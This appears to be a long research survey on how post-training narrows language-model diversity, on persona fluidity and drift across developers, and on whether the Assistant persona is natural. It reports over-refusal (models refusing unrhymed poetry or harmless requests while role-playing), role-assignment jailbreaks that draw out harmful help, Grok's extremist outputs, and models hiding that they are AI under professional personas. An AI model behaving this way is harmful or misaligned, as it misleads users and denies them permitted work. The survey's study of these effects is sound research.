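| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The broader examples gave Instruct back about 40% of the variety that Think's fine-tuning had removed, but preference training then removed most of that gain. The two versions therefore lost variety at different stages and ended with similar amounts. Their data differed in more than the number of teachers, so the comparison doesn't show that more teachers would always help. All models ran at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, which probably made the base model look less varied than it normally is.

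A third version, trained only with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, without fine-tuning or preference training, kept 93% of the variety on average. It was also much less capable, solving 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Typicality bias could explain much of the variety Instruct lost during preference training, but hardly any of what Think lost. If two related teachers wrote all the fine-tuning examples, the model learns a narrow range of answers even if no judge prefers them. This loss is easy to miss because post-trained models often use more varied wording than base models. On a set of story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

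### Asking for the variety back

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The model answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but even a typical list contains several jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that when the user also asks for probabilities, the most typical response is a spread of answers close to the distribution the model learned in pre-training. The probabilities Claude Sonnet 4 gave for naming each US state closely matched how often the states appeared in a large web corpus. With an ordinary prompt, it mostly named California and Texas.

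Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompting. It recovered about 67% of the base model's variety on poems with the fully preference-trained Tülu model, compared with 24% for an ordinary prompt. The larger models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained more than the smaller ones. Some of the variety therefore survives post-training, even though ordinary prompts don't reveal it.

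It is less clear that the probabilities themselves help. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and the request with probabilities scored 3.01. For poems, adding the probabilities made a larger difference, raising the score from 2.07 to 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that requesting probabilities had little benefit over simply asking for all possible answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, which covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with the probabilities. For a small Llama model, the probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

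### Similarity between different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching between models added little variety. They studied more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to chatbots. At a temperature of 1.0, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers by different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, starting "Empower Your Journey".

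Jiang and colleagues don't know why the models are so alike. They suggest that the models may share sources of training data or have been trained on text written by other models. Post-training could also contribute if judges have similar preferences, but they didn't compare base models with their post-trained versions.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the size of the effect. In the best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers appeared to form two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each answer compared time to, and found that the answers didn't fall into two groups. They also object to the baseline, in which random pairs of answers had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Most of those pairs answered unrelated requests, while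 any two answers about time will share some content. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Human answers to the same requests would be a better baseline, because if fifty people were asked for a metaphor about time, many of them would probably mention a river too.

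### What happens to people's writing

When people use chatbots to edit their drafts, the same habits can spread to texts by many authors. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), using over 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Most of the texts are Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, which the team used to track monthly variation in writing complexity from 2018.

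After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the variance of complexity trended downward in the stories, abstracts and news articles. It had already been falling among the abstracts, and then fell faster. Increases in the share of AI-written text predicted later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. These are associations over time, and changes in who was writing could also have contributed.

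More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Sourati and colleagues with 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished each text under neutral instructions, such as to rephrase it or correct its grammar. They report that rewriting reduced the variance of complexity by 21% to 50%. The meaning mostly survived, with 87% of similarity scores between originals and rewrites above 0.95. In one exception to the trend, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, but the increase was not statistically significant.

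Rewriting also removed clues about who wrote the texts. Software trained on the original texts was worse at predicting an author's age, gender, politics and personality from the rewritten versions. When it was wrong, it more often took the authors to be older, male and Democrats.

The experiment compares human originals with rewrites by chat models, so it can't separate the effect of post-training from that of pre-training. Pre-training already teaches a model to prefer likely wording, which is the explanation Sourati and colleagues emphasise. The task itself also removes some variety, because correcting grammar makes texts more alike whoever does it. To measure the effect of post-training, researchers could show a base model examples of edited texts until it learned the task, then compare its rewrites with those of its post-trained version and of human editors.

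### When narrowing is an improvement

Variety isn't always good. A user who asks for the boiling point of water wants the same answer every time, and a base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. On school mathematics problems, OLMo's base version was right 56% of the time and its Think version 93%. To check how much of the lost variety came from removing mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers alone. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing mistakes. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, but most users don't need several ways to solve the same equation.

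The defence is weaker if the most frequent answer is wrong. On questions about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every OLMo version less accurate than its single best guess, because the models' answers had converged on the misconception. Asking again would then only make a user more confident in the mistake.

The loss of variety is harder to evaluate in fiction, where post-training may also improve individual stories. On story prompts, the base model's 16 samples contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 after full post-training. But GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the post-trained stories over 97% of the time. If the judge's taste is any guide, the post-trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one bedtime story, but its lack of variety is a problem for an editor who receives a hundred submissions written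 with it. The narrowing can also keep models from following a request. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a commentary on the essayist Gwern's website, mentions models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry.

In **brainstorming**, the harm depends on how people use the ideas. One person who asks for twenty café names can get a reasonable spread, especially by asking for them all at once. But if every café owner in town asks, they may all receive the same twenty. Karouzos and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas. Brainstorming is a common use, making up about 15% of the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected.

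Surveys measure the range of people's opinions, so a model used to produce **simulated survey respondents** gives wrong results if it narrows that range. Suppose 50% of a town's residents want a park, 30% a library and 20% more parking. A model with γ = 3 that started with these proportions would report 78%, 17% and 5%. Each simulated resident would sound plausible, but a town council relying on the results would conclude that hardly anyone wanted parking. Sourati and colleagues cite several studies in which models failed to reproduce the psychological variety of human populations on questionnaires about personality and values. On tasks about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues measured some of OLMo Think's steepest losses of variety, up to 79%, though their scores can't show which viewpoints disappeared.

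Zhang and colleagues also tested their prompting method by having models simulate people whom someone tries to persuade to donate to the charity Save the Children. The method brought the distribution of donations closer to that of the real participants. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model trained on the human conversations, although the simulated people still used more complicated language than real ones. But a model that recovers its pre-training distribution may not match the distribution of answers the public would give. Web pages mention California often for many reasons, so the number of mentions is a poor guide to how many people would name it in an interview.

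## How readily models from different developers take on other personas

A model that simulates a town's residents has to sound like many different people rather than like the Assistant. Persona fluidity is how readily a model takes on another persona and how fully it drops its default one. It has four parts, and researchers measure each one differently.

| Part of fluidity | What a test measures | Example |
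|---|---|---|
| Adopting a role on request | How well the first answers fit the requested character | The model writes as a ship's cook when asked |
| Keeping the role | How well later answers still fit | It is still a cook after a hundred questions about travel and tax |
| Drifting without a request | How far the default persona changes when nobody asks | After hours of debugging, the Assistant names a favourite programming language |
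| Accepting a different identity | Whether the model endorses a new account of what it is | Told that it is a single conversation and not a trained network, it rates that description highly |

A model can drift readily over a long session and still have strong preferences about its identity. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, drifted more after a long coding session than any other model they tested fully. But in a separate experiment on identity, the same model strongly preferred some descriptions of itself over others, whichever description its instructions contained.

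### What developers say they want

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to take on roles easily, like an actor who changes voice and manner for a part but keeps the same values and personality. A business can give Claude another name and character, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic also wants Claude to resist attempts to unsettle its sense of self, for example through role-play or claims that it has a hidden true self.

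OpenAI's Model Spec treats most style rules as defaults that developers and users can override, but they can't override its safety rules. ChatGPT also has preset personalities. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, there were four, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI renamed them and added more with GPT-5.1 that November, and in December it added controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. These settings are meant to change only the style of the answers, although the Nerdy personality apparently helped spread a habit of mentioning goblins to the rest of ChatGPT.

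xAI launched Grok in 2023 as a witty chatbot with a rebellious streak. In early July 2025, its published instructions told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had been live for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions to speak bluntly without fear of giving offence, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts.

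If xAI's explanation is right, Grok took on personas too readily, because it adopted the persona of whoever was talking to it. But xAI published no comparison of Grok's answers with and without each instruction. Within days of the apology, xAI released animated companions with their own personas, so it still treated a choice of characters as a selling point.

Other developers' published designs are much shorter. Google's description of its approach to the Gemini app emphasises following the user's directions and adapting to their needs, within safety limits. In April 2025, Meta suggested a system prompt for Llama 4 instructing it to be companionable and confident in conversation, switch easily between tones and avoid preachy phrases. Alibaba's default prompt for Qwen 2.5 gives the model little more than a name, a maker and the role of a helpful assistant, and DeepSeek advised R1 users not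 to use a system prompt. These texts concern models from 2024 and 2025 or describe general aims, so they are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### When users lose a persona

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, and some described GPT-4o as a friend or a creative partner whose warmth the new model lacked. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and users protested again. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that the earlier complaints had influenced the personality of newer models and the controls for adjusting their warmth.

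Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people. The users who protested were self-selected, so their reaction shows how strongly some users valued GPT-4o's persona, but not how most users felt. If models could take on any persona completely, a newer model could have imitated GPT-4o. A friendlier setting can reproduce its warmth, but probably not all the small habits that made it familiar.

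### Character training, step by step

A developer can also change the default persona itself through character training, which is post-training aimed at a model's traits and manner. Commercial developers don't publish their full methods, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version in *Open Character Training*. They used it to give 11 personas, including sarcastic, remorseful, loving and malicious ones, to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024), Qwen 2.5 7B (September 2024) and Gemma 3 4B (March 2025).

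The first step is to write a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous assistant, for example, includes a statement that the assistant isn't afraid to tease gently.

The second step is distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution as a system prompt and answers a set of requests in character. The small model answers the same requests without the constitution. Direct preference optimisation then treats the larger model's answer c as preferred and the small model's answer d as rejected. For each request x, it reduces the loss

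−log σ( β · [ log(π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x)) − log(π(d|x) / π_ref(d|x)) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model at the start, β is 0.1 and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the answer in character gains probability relative to the plain one. The aim is the same as in Anthropic's early context distillation.

In the third step, introspection, the newly trained model writes more about its own character. It produces 10,000 answers to self-reflection prompts, such as a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both speakers. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts then teaches the model details that the constitution left out. For instance, a version of Llama with a relaxed character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

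#### Results of the open method

To check whether the new character had become the default, Maiya and colleagues told each model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the persona from the answer. Models given a persona only by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. On average, the classifier identified the persona more often in character-trained models than in prompted models or models steered through their activations.

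In a harder test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual voice, and the trained model had to continue after the user asked to hear more. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often a judge model rated the fully trained model's answers as more coherent than those of the same model with only a system prompt.

| Model | F1 after distillation only | F1 after all steps | Preferred to a prompted persona |
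|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 57% |

Training also made the three models more alike. The team had each model choose between pairs of traits such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and ranked about 150 traits by how often the model expressed them. The average correlation between different models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution.

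The team reports almost no loss of general ability, except in the malicious persona, whose constitution prescribes misleading advice. That is broadly true, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge of coherence, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. All the trained models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the method might work differently on a frontier model.

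Developers can evidently choose among very different default personas. But when a persona persists despite instructions to drop it, users have less control over the model's style. Someone who tires of a sarcastic assistant, for example, may find that asking for plain answers doesn't fully work.

### Adopting a role: villains are hardest

In the Moral RolePlay benchmark, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to play 800 characters from fiction, such as Jean Valjean and Joffrey Baratheon. There were 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and supplied a character profile and a scene. A judge model looked for inconsistencies and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

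S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of these ratings, M the highest single rating and T the number of turns the character spoke. A character with two slips rated 3 and 2 in six turns would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The large drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not outright evil. This selection includes the best and worst of the 18 entries on the villain leaderboard.

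| Model | Released | Score for villains | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 (Zhipu) | September 2025 | 2.96 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, with reasoning | August 2025 | 2.82 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 2.75 | 4 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2.70 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | 2.56 | 10 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 2.54 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | 2.48 | 16 |
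| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 2.33 | 18 |

In one scene, a scheming fairy queen confronts a paranoid king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations, whereas Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, had the characters shout insults and threats. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played flawed but good characters well, scoring 3.37, so it does not struggle with role-play in general.

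The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Loyal characters lost more points on average than cruel ones, even among the paragons, and no developer trains models to avoid loyalty. The study also didn't compare models before and after safety training. The gap between first and last place is small, only a little more than the deduction for one minor slip.

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave personas to five open-weight models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, all released in 2024 or early 2025, and had them answer surveys, write essays and chat. They measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 if every answer expresses the same trait and 1 if the answers are evenly split. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.07 when playing happy or sad people, 0.23 for occupations, 0.27 for personality types and 0.40 for political positions. The models had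 difficulty staying antagonistic or careless, which conflict with the Assistant's agreeable and conscientious manner.

A model playing a person should also change about as much as a person would when circumstances change. In Ma and Wang's *Exploring Personality Trait Change of LLM-Based AI Systems*, models filled in a personality questionnaire before and after prompts that, for example, placed them at a party or told them they had just divorced. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed, while some other models changed more than people do. The models tested also included GPT-4o and Claude 2.0, which dates from 2023, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

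### Keeping the role

Most tests of role-play stop after a few exchanges. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran conversations of more than 100 exchanges. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 families, all released in 2025. In some conversations, users interviewed the character about its life. In others, they asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

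The models drifted out of character in both settings, and did so faster when users wanted practical help. They showed less knowledge of the character, matched its style less closely and became less consistent, and their personality scores moved towards those of the same models with no role. The conversations were well within the models' length limits, so the start was still in their input. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that models playing a role at first followed general instructions less well than the default Assistant, but that this gap narrowed as the role faded. Models probably revert to the Assistant when asked for help because answering such requests is what the Assistant does.

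#### An agent that stopped being Paul

Sometimes a role disappears suddenly rather than fading. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studies Paul, a personal agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Paul received regular automatic messages, called heartbeats, that prompted it to check for anything needing attention. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, it answered a greeting from its user by referring to Paul as someone else.

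The failures occurred because the software sent Paul's description only when a session began. On later turns the conversation history remained, but the system prompt had shrunk from 44,654 to 27,478 characters and no longer mentioned Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected the repeated heartbeats, but 46 tests with the description always in the system prompt produced no failures.

He then reproduced the fault deliberately. None of 20 sessions failed when the description was present on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed without it, and a single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure. When the agent had a rich conversation with a person instead of a heartbeat, none of 20 sessions lost track of who Paul was, even without the description. Restoring the description fixed the fault in every session in which he tried it.

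The loss was not always visible. When users contradicted the confused agents, about a third of the agents resumed normal conversation. In a further test, Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose prompt still contained the description. He revised the categories used for these counts after the raters disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result.

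The agents mostly identified themselves as Claude. They may have been returning to their trained default, but the remaining system prompt came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and may have suggested that identity. The study covers only one model, so it can't show whether Claude returns to its default more readily than GPT or Gemini.

### Drifting without being asked

To measure drift in coding, Ding and colleagues took a real session of 1,242 user turns with Claude Code and copied the conversation at 12 points. They put a personal question to each copy, for example about its favourite programming language, then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the Assistant).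 Drift is the average of

(score after filler) − (score after the real session).

In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after the session it might choose Python and praise its quick feedback. The team tested 23 models from ten organisations, and 17 drifted by at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 stayed close to zero. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted how much a model drifted. The drift appeared early and didn't grow steadily. Summarising the conversation to save space, which coding tools do automatically, didn't reliably reverse it.

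An extension in September 2026 covered newer models. Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) drifted most, at 1.20. GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. Newer models are therefore not generally more stable, even when comparing models from the same developer.

These numbers have limitations. In the team's larger analysis of 57 sessions, judges from different model families disagreed about whether there was any drift on average, though they largely agreed on which models drifted more. All 23 models in the main comparison continued a transcript written by Claude, so models from other companies may have partly copied Claude's voice. The scale is also based on the assumption that the Assistant should decline to have favourites, but a developer who wants a model with opinions might prefer the answer about Python. The models still almost always identified themselves as AIs.

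The results could be consistent with those of Lu and colleagues, even though Lu's models stayed close to the Assistant while coding and moved away in therapy-like conversations. Lu's team measured the models' internal activity while they wrote code, whereas Ding's team judged answers to personal questions asked afterwards. A model could write code entirely as the Assistant and still answer differently when the subject changes.

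### Accepting a different account of what one is

Another experiment, in 2026, tested whether models accept new descriptions of themselves. Researchers used 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Alibaba and Zhipu, ranging from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 (both February 2026). They gave each model a system prompt describing its identity, then asked it to rate switching to each of seven descriptions, from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). The average ratings exclude a model's rating of the description it already had.

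| Description of the model's identity | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Its trained parameters | +0.59 |
| The same description in other words | +0.58 |
| Its character, as a stable pattern of behaviour | +0.58 |
| A professional role | −0.02 |
| Membership of a research project | −0.81 |
| A list of rules to follow | −0.96 |
| Its trained parameters, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

Rewording made almost no difference, so the models responded to meaning. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) was the main exception and gave the professional role its highest rating, +1.15. The researchers think this reflects OpenAI's post-training, but they didn't test that.

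A second experiment with 13 of these models used only coherent identities, plus a bare statement that the model was an AI assistant. Models told that they were their parameters, their character or a single conversation put that identity first 75% to 96% of the time. Models given only the bare statement preferred a different identity 84% of the time.

The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from the identity on offer and how much from the one already assigned. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max, the identity on offer explained 50% to 55%, so these models had firm preferences. For Grok 4.1 Fast and o3, the assigned identity explained 47% to 55%, so they were the most accepting of whatever identity they were given. The two oldest models in the first experiment, both versions of GPT-4, distinguished less sharply between the descriptions than newer models did,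 but Grok 4.1 Fast is recent (November 2025) and still very accepting.

A follow-up gave five models identities with built-in contradictions. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 rated their assigned identity above all the alternatives in every set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes explained them away, for example by treating them as deliberate traps and endorsing the rest of the identity.

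Models' ratings of a hypothetical switch to another persona are indirect evidence, because nobody checked whether the models went on to behave differently. Developers also train models in how to describe themselves, so their ratings may partly reflect that training.

### Where the rankings disagree

Much of the evidence from these tests contradicts any general claim that one developer's models take on personas more readily than another's. Grok ranks near the bottom at playing villains but near the top at accepting an assigned identity, although the tests used different versions (Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast). Qwen3 Max is more consistent, as it came last at playing villains and also showed firm preferences about its identity. Claude Opus 4.1 plays villains poorly and hardly drifts while coding, but Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released two months later, drifts a lot.

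No study has measured all four parts of fluidity on the same current models. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, for example, appear only in the drift measurements, so it is unknown whether they play villains better or accept new identities more readily than 2025 models.

### Holding a model near its default

Lu's team limited drift in their replayed conversations with a method they call activation capping, which keeps a model's activations above a minimum on the Assistant Axis. They set this minimum near the Assistant's typical value and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

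Researchers tested a cap on the network's activations using 1,100 prompts that assign the model a role, such as a violent extremist, to elicit harmful help. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the three models studied, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for harmful questions with no role. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Users of a commercial chatbot can't apply the method because they don't have access to the network's activations.

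A simpler way to restore the cautious manner is to remind the model during the conversation that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences. In Ding and colleagues' tests, a short exchange of this kind worked in nearly all models. Repeating the task's instructions had a similar effect, so the reminder seems to work as a general reset.

### Stability against usefulness

A cap on distance from the Assistant can't easily block harmful roles while allowing harmless ones. Lu's team found that the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, though a model playing the demon gives harmful answers more often. A cap strict enough to keep a model from playing the demon might therefore also keep it from playing the angel well. The team's tests of the cap's side effects did not include fiction.

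Novelists and game designers need characters who lie well, as do teachers who want students to practise spotting manipulation. A simulated town needs some selfish and careless residents. A model that writes every scheming character as a shouting bully misrepresents people in these uses. It may also offer little protection, since writing open threats is no safer than writing subtle lies.

The case for stability is stronger when a role changes what a model is willing to do outside the story. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study, at the start of long conversations, models playing a character were more likely than the default Assistant both to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones.

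Honesty about being an AI is another reason to keep part of the default personality. A patient who asks a simulated doctor about its training needs to know whether the answer is invented. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) examined 19,200 responses by 16 open-weight models that had been told they were human professionals. Some models that readily acknowledged being an AI under neutral instructions did so much less often in these roles. How often a model disclosed this in one profession poorly predicted how often it did so in another, and the particular model mattered more than its size.

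*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes a compromise: a model can stay in role but should answer truthfully when someone directly asks whether it is an AI. This resembles Anthropic's comparison with an actor and leaves most of the voice free to change. It would suit a user who misses GPT-4o's warmth, because a chatbot can be affectionate, sarcastic or terse and still admit that it is an AI. The rule needs an exception for Turing tests, mystery games and other cases where people knowingly ask to be deceived.

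## Whether the default persona is natural

Models playing a role often drift back to the Assistant when users ask for practical help, which can make the Assistant look natural. "Natural" has at least three meanings here. A persona is **likely** if a base model would tend to produce it after pre-training alone. It is **easy to adopt** if a base model needs little further training or prompting to take it on. It is **undistorted** if its traits don't come from a developer's purposes, such as selling subscriptions or avoiding lawsuits.

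A persona can be natural in the sense that it is easy to prompt, likely to appear without prompting, or undistorted by anyone's interests, and it can be natural in one of these senses but not another. A one-line prompt can produce a pirate, but a pirate is an unlikely source of advice about tax returns. If a supermarket filled the web with millions of gushing product descriptions, a base model trained on them would be likely to describe soup that way, but only because the supermarket wanted to sell soup. A native speaker of a language with almost no written texts would be an undistorted persona, but one that is unlikely to appear and hard to prompt.

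Claude's friendliness isn't undistorted, since Marks and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic trains Claude to be warm. It could still be likely or cheap.

### The argument from inheritance

The main argument that the Assistant is natural has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Base models already represent helpful professionals.
2. A few examples are enough to turn a base model into an assistant.
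3. Post-training therefore only selects a character that was already there.

The first premise has good support. For example, when Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant, their text featured more therapists and consultants. But base models also represent trolls and pirates. *On the functional self of LLMs* argues that a base model has no reason to identify with any one source it predicts, and that consistent personas develop during post-training. So helpful professionals could be common in the corpus without being any base model's default.

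#### LIMA and the thousand examples

The second premise is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which kind of format to use with people. To test this, they created a model, also called LIMA, by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, without any preference training. Crowd workers compared answers to 300 prompts and rated LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although none of its training examples was a dialogue.

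So making an assistant took few examples even in 2023, but those examples were far from a random sample of human writing. Zhou and colleagues wanted answers in the style of a helpful AI, so they removed Stack Exchange answers that used the first person or were shorter than 1,200 characters. They chose Reddit posts by hand because the most popular replies there tended to be jokes or trolling. They also wrote 200 of the answers themselves, many of which began by acknowledging the question.

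Refusals also needed examples, so the team included 13 malicious or toxic prompts with answers that partly or fully refused. The trained model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten malicious ones.

#### URIAL and the words that change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how post-training changes a model's answers word by word. They had a chat model answer questions, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the answer, given the text before it. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Many of the others were words such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember". The two models' predictions also differed more at the start of an answer than later on.

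Lin and colleagues take this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which it is for knowledge. It suggests nearly the opposite for personality, because thanks, apologies and reminders make up much of a chatbot's manner. If post-training mainly changes these words, it mainly changes how the Assistant comes across.

The method also makes the base model look more like an assistant than it is. The base model predicts each token from what the chat model has already written, and after an opening such as "Thank you for asking!" a helpful answer is the obvious continuation. On its own, it might have repeated the question. A small share of unusual tokens can also make an answer very improbable. In an answer of 100 tokens, about eight would fall outside the base model's top three predictions. If, for illustration, it gave each of those eight a 5% chance, it would produce them all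 only once in about 26 billion attempts. This isn't the chance of getting the persona, because other answers could sound just as much like the Assistant.

Lin and colleagues also turned base models into assistants without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three sample answers before the user's question. On their tests, it let strong base models match or outperform some post-trained ones, including Llama 2 70B Chat. Each sample answer affirms the question, lists points in detail and ends with an engaging summary that includes safety disclaimers. The team had noticed that people preferred ChatGPT's structured, polite answers to plain ones, and restyled the samples to match. URIAL therefore shows that a base model can copy a chatbot's manner from three examples, but it doesn't show that the model would have adopted that manner on its own. The same limit applies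 to Anthropic's fourteen invented conversations.

#### What later studies found

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Performance on standard tests kept improving as a power law, so each doubling of the examples brought a similar proportional gain. Post-training also made models better at using new knowledge. They conclude that the hypothesis is an over-simplification at best. Their objection mainly concerns abilities such as reasoning, so a model could still learn an assistant's manner from far fewer examples than it needs to solve problems well.

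Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a precise form. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, for someone who already has a model with parameters θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

Here P is a program that can use the model, and len(P) is its length in bits. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. If short programs are enough for good performance on many difficult tasks, adapting the model is superficial in this sense.

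With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, the base model OLMo 3 32B solved 72.2% of a set of school mathematics problems. With an empty prompt, none of the three base models tested solved more than 29.6%. The models needed programs of slightly more than a megabyte for their best results on instruction-following. This helps reconcile the earlier findings, because a model can perform well with very little information but needs much more to perform at its best. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs might exist.

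None of these tasks concerns personality, but the definition shows why a persona that takes few bits to specify need not be a likely one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress prompts and training examples with the model itself, so a text to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. If one speaker in ten in the corpus resembles the Assistant, identifying that kind of speaker ideally takes −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.3 bits. If only one in a million does, it takes about 20 bits, less than three characters of uncompressed text occupy. A real prompt is much less efficient, but the difference between specifying a common kind of speaker and a very rare one is still tiny compared with 4,358 bits.

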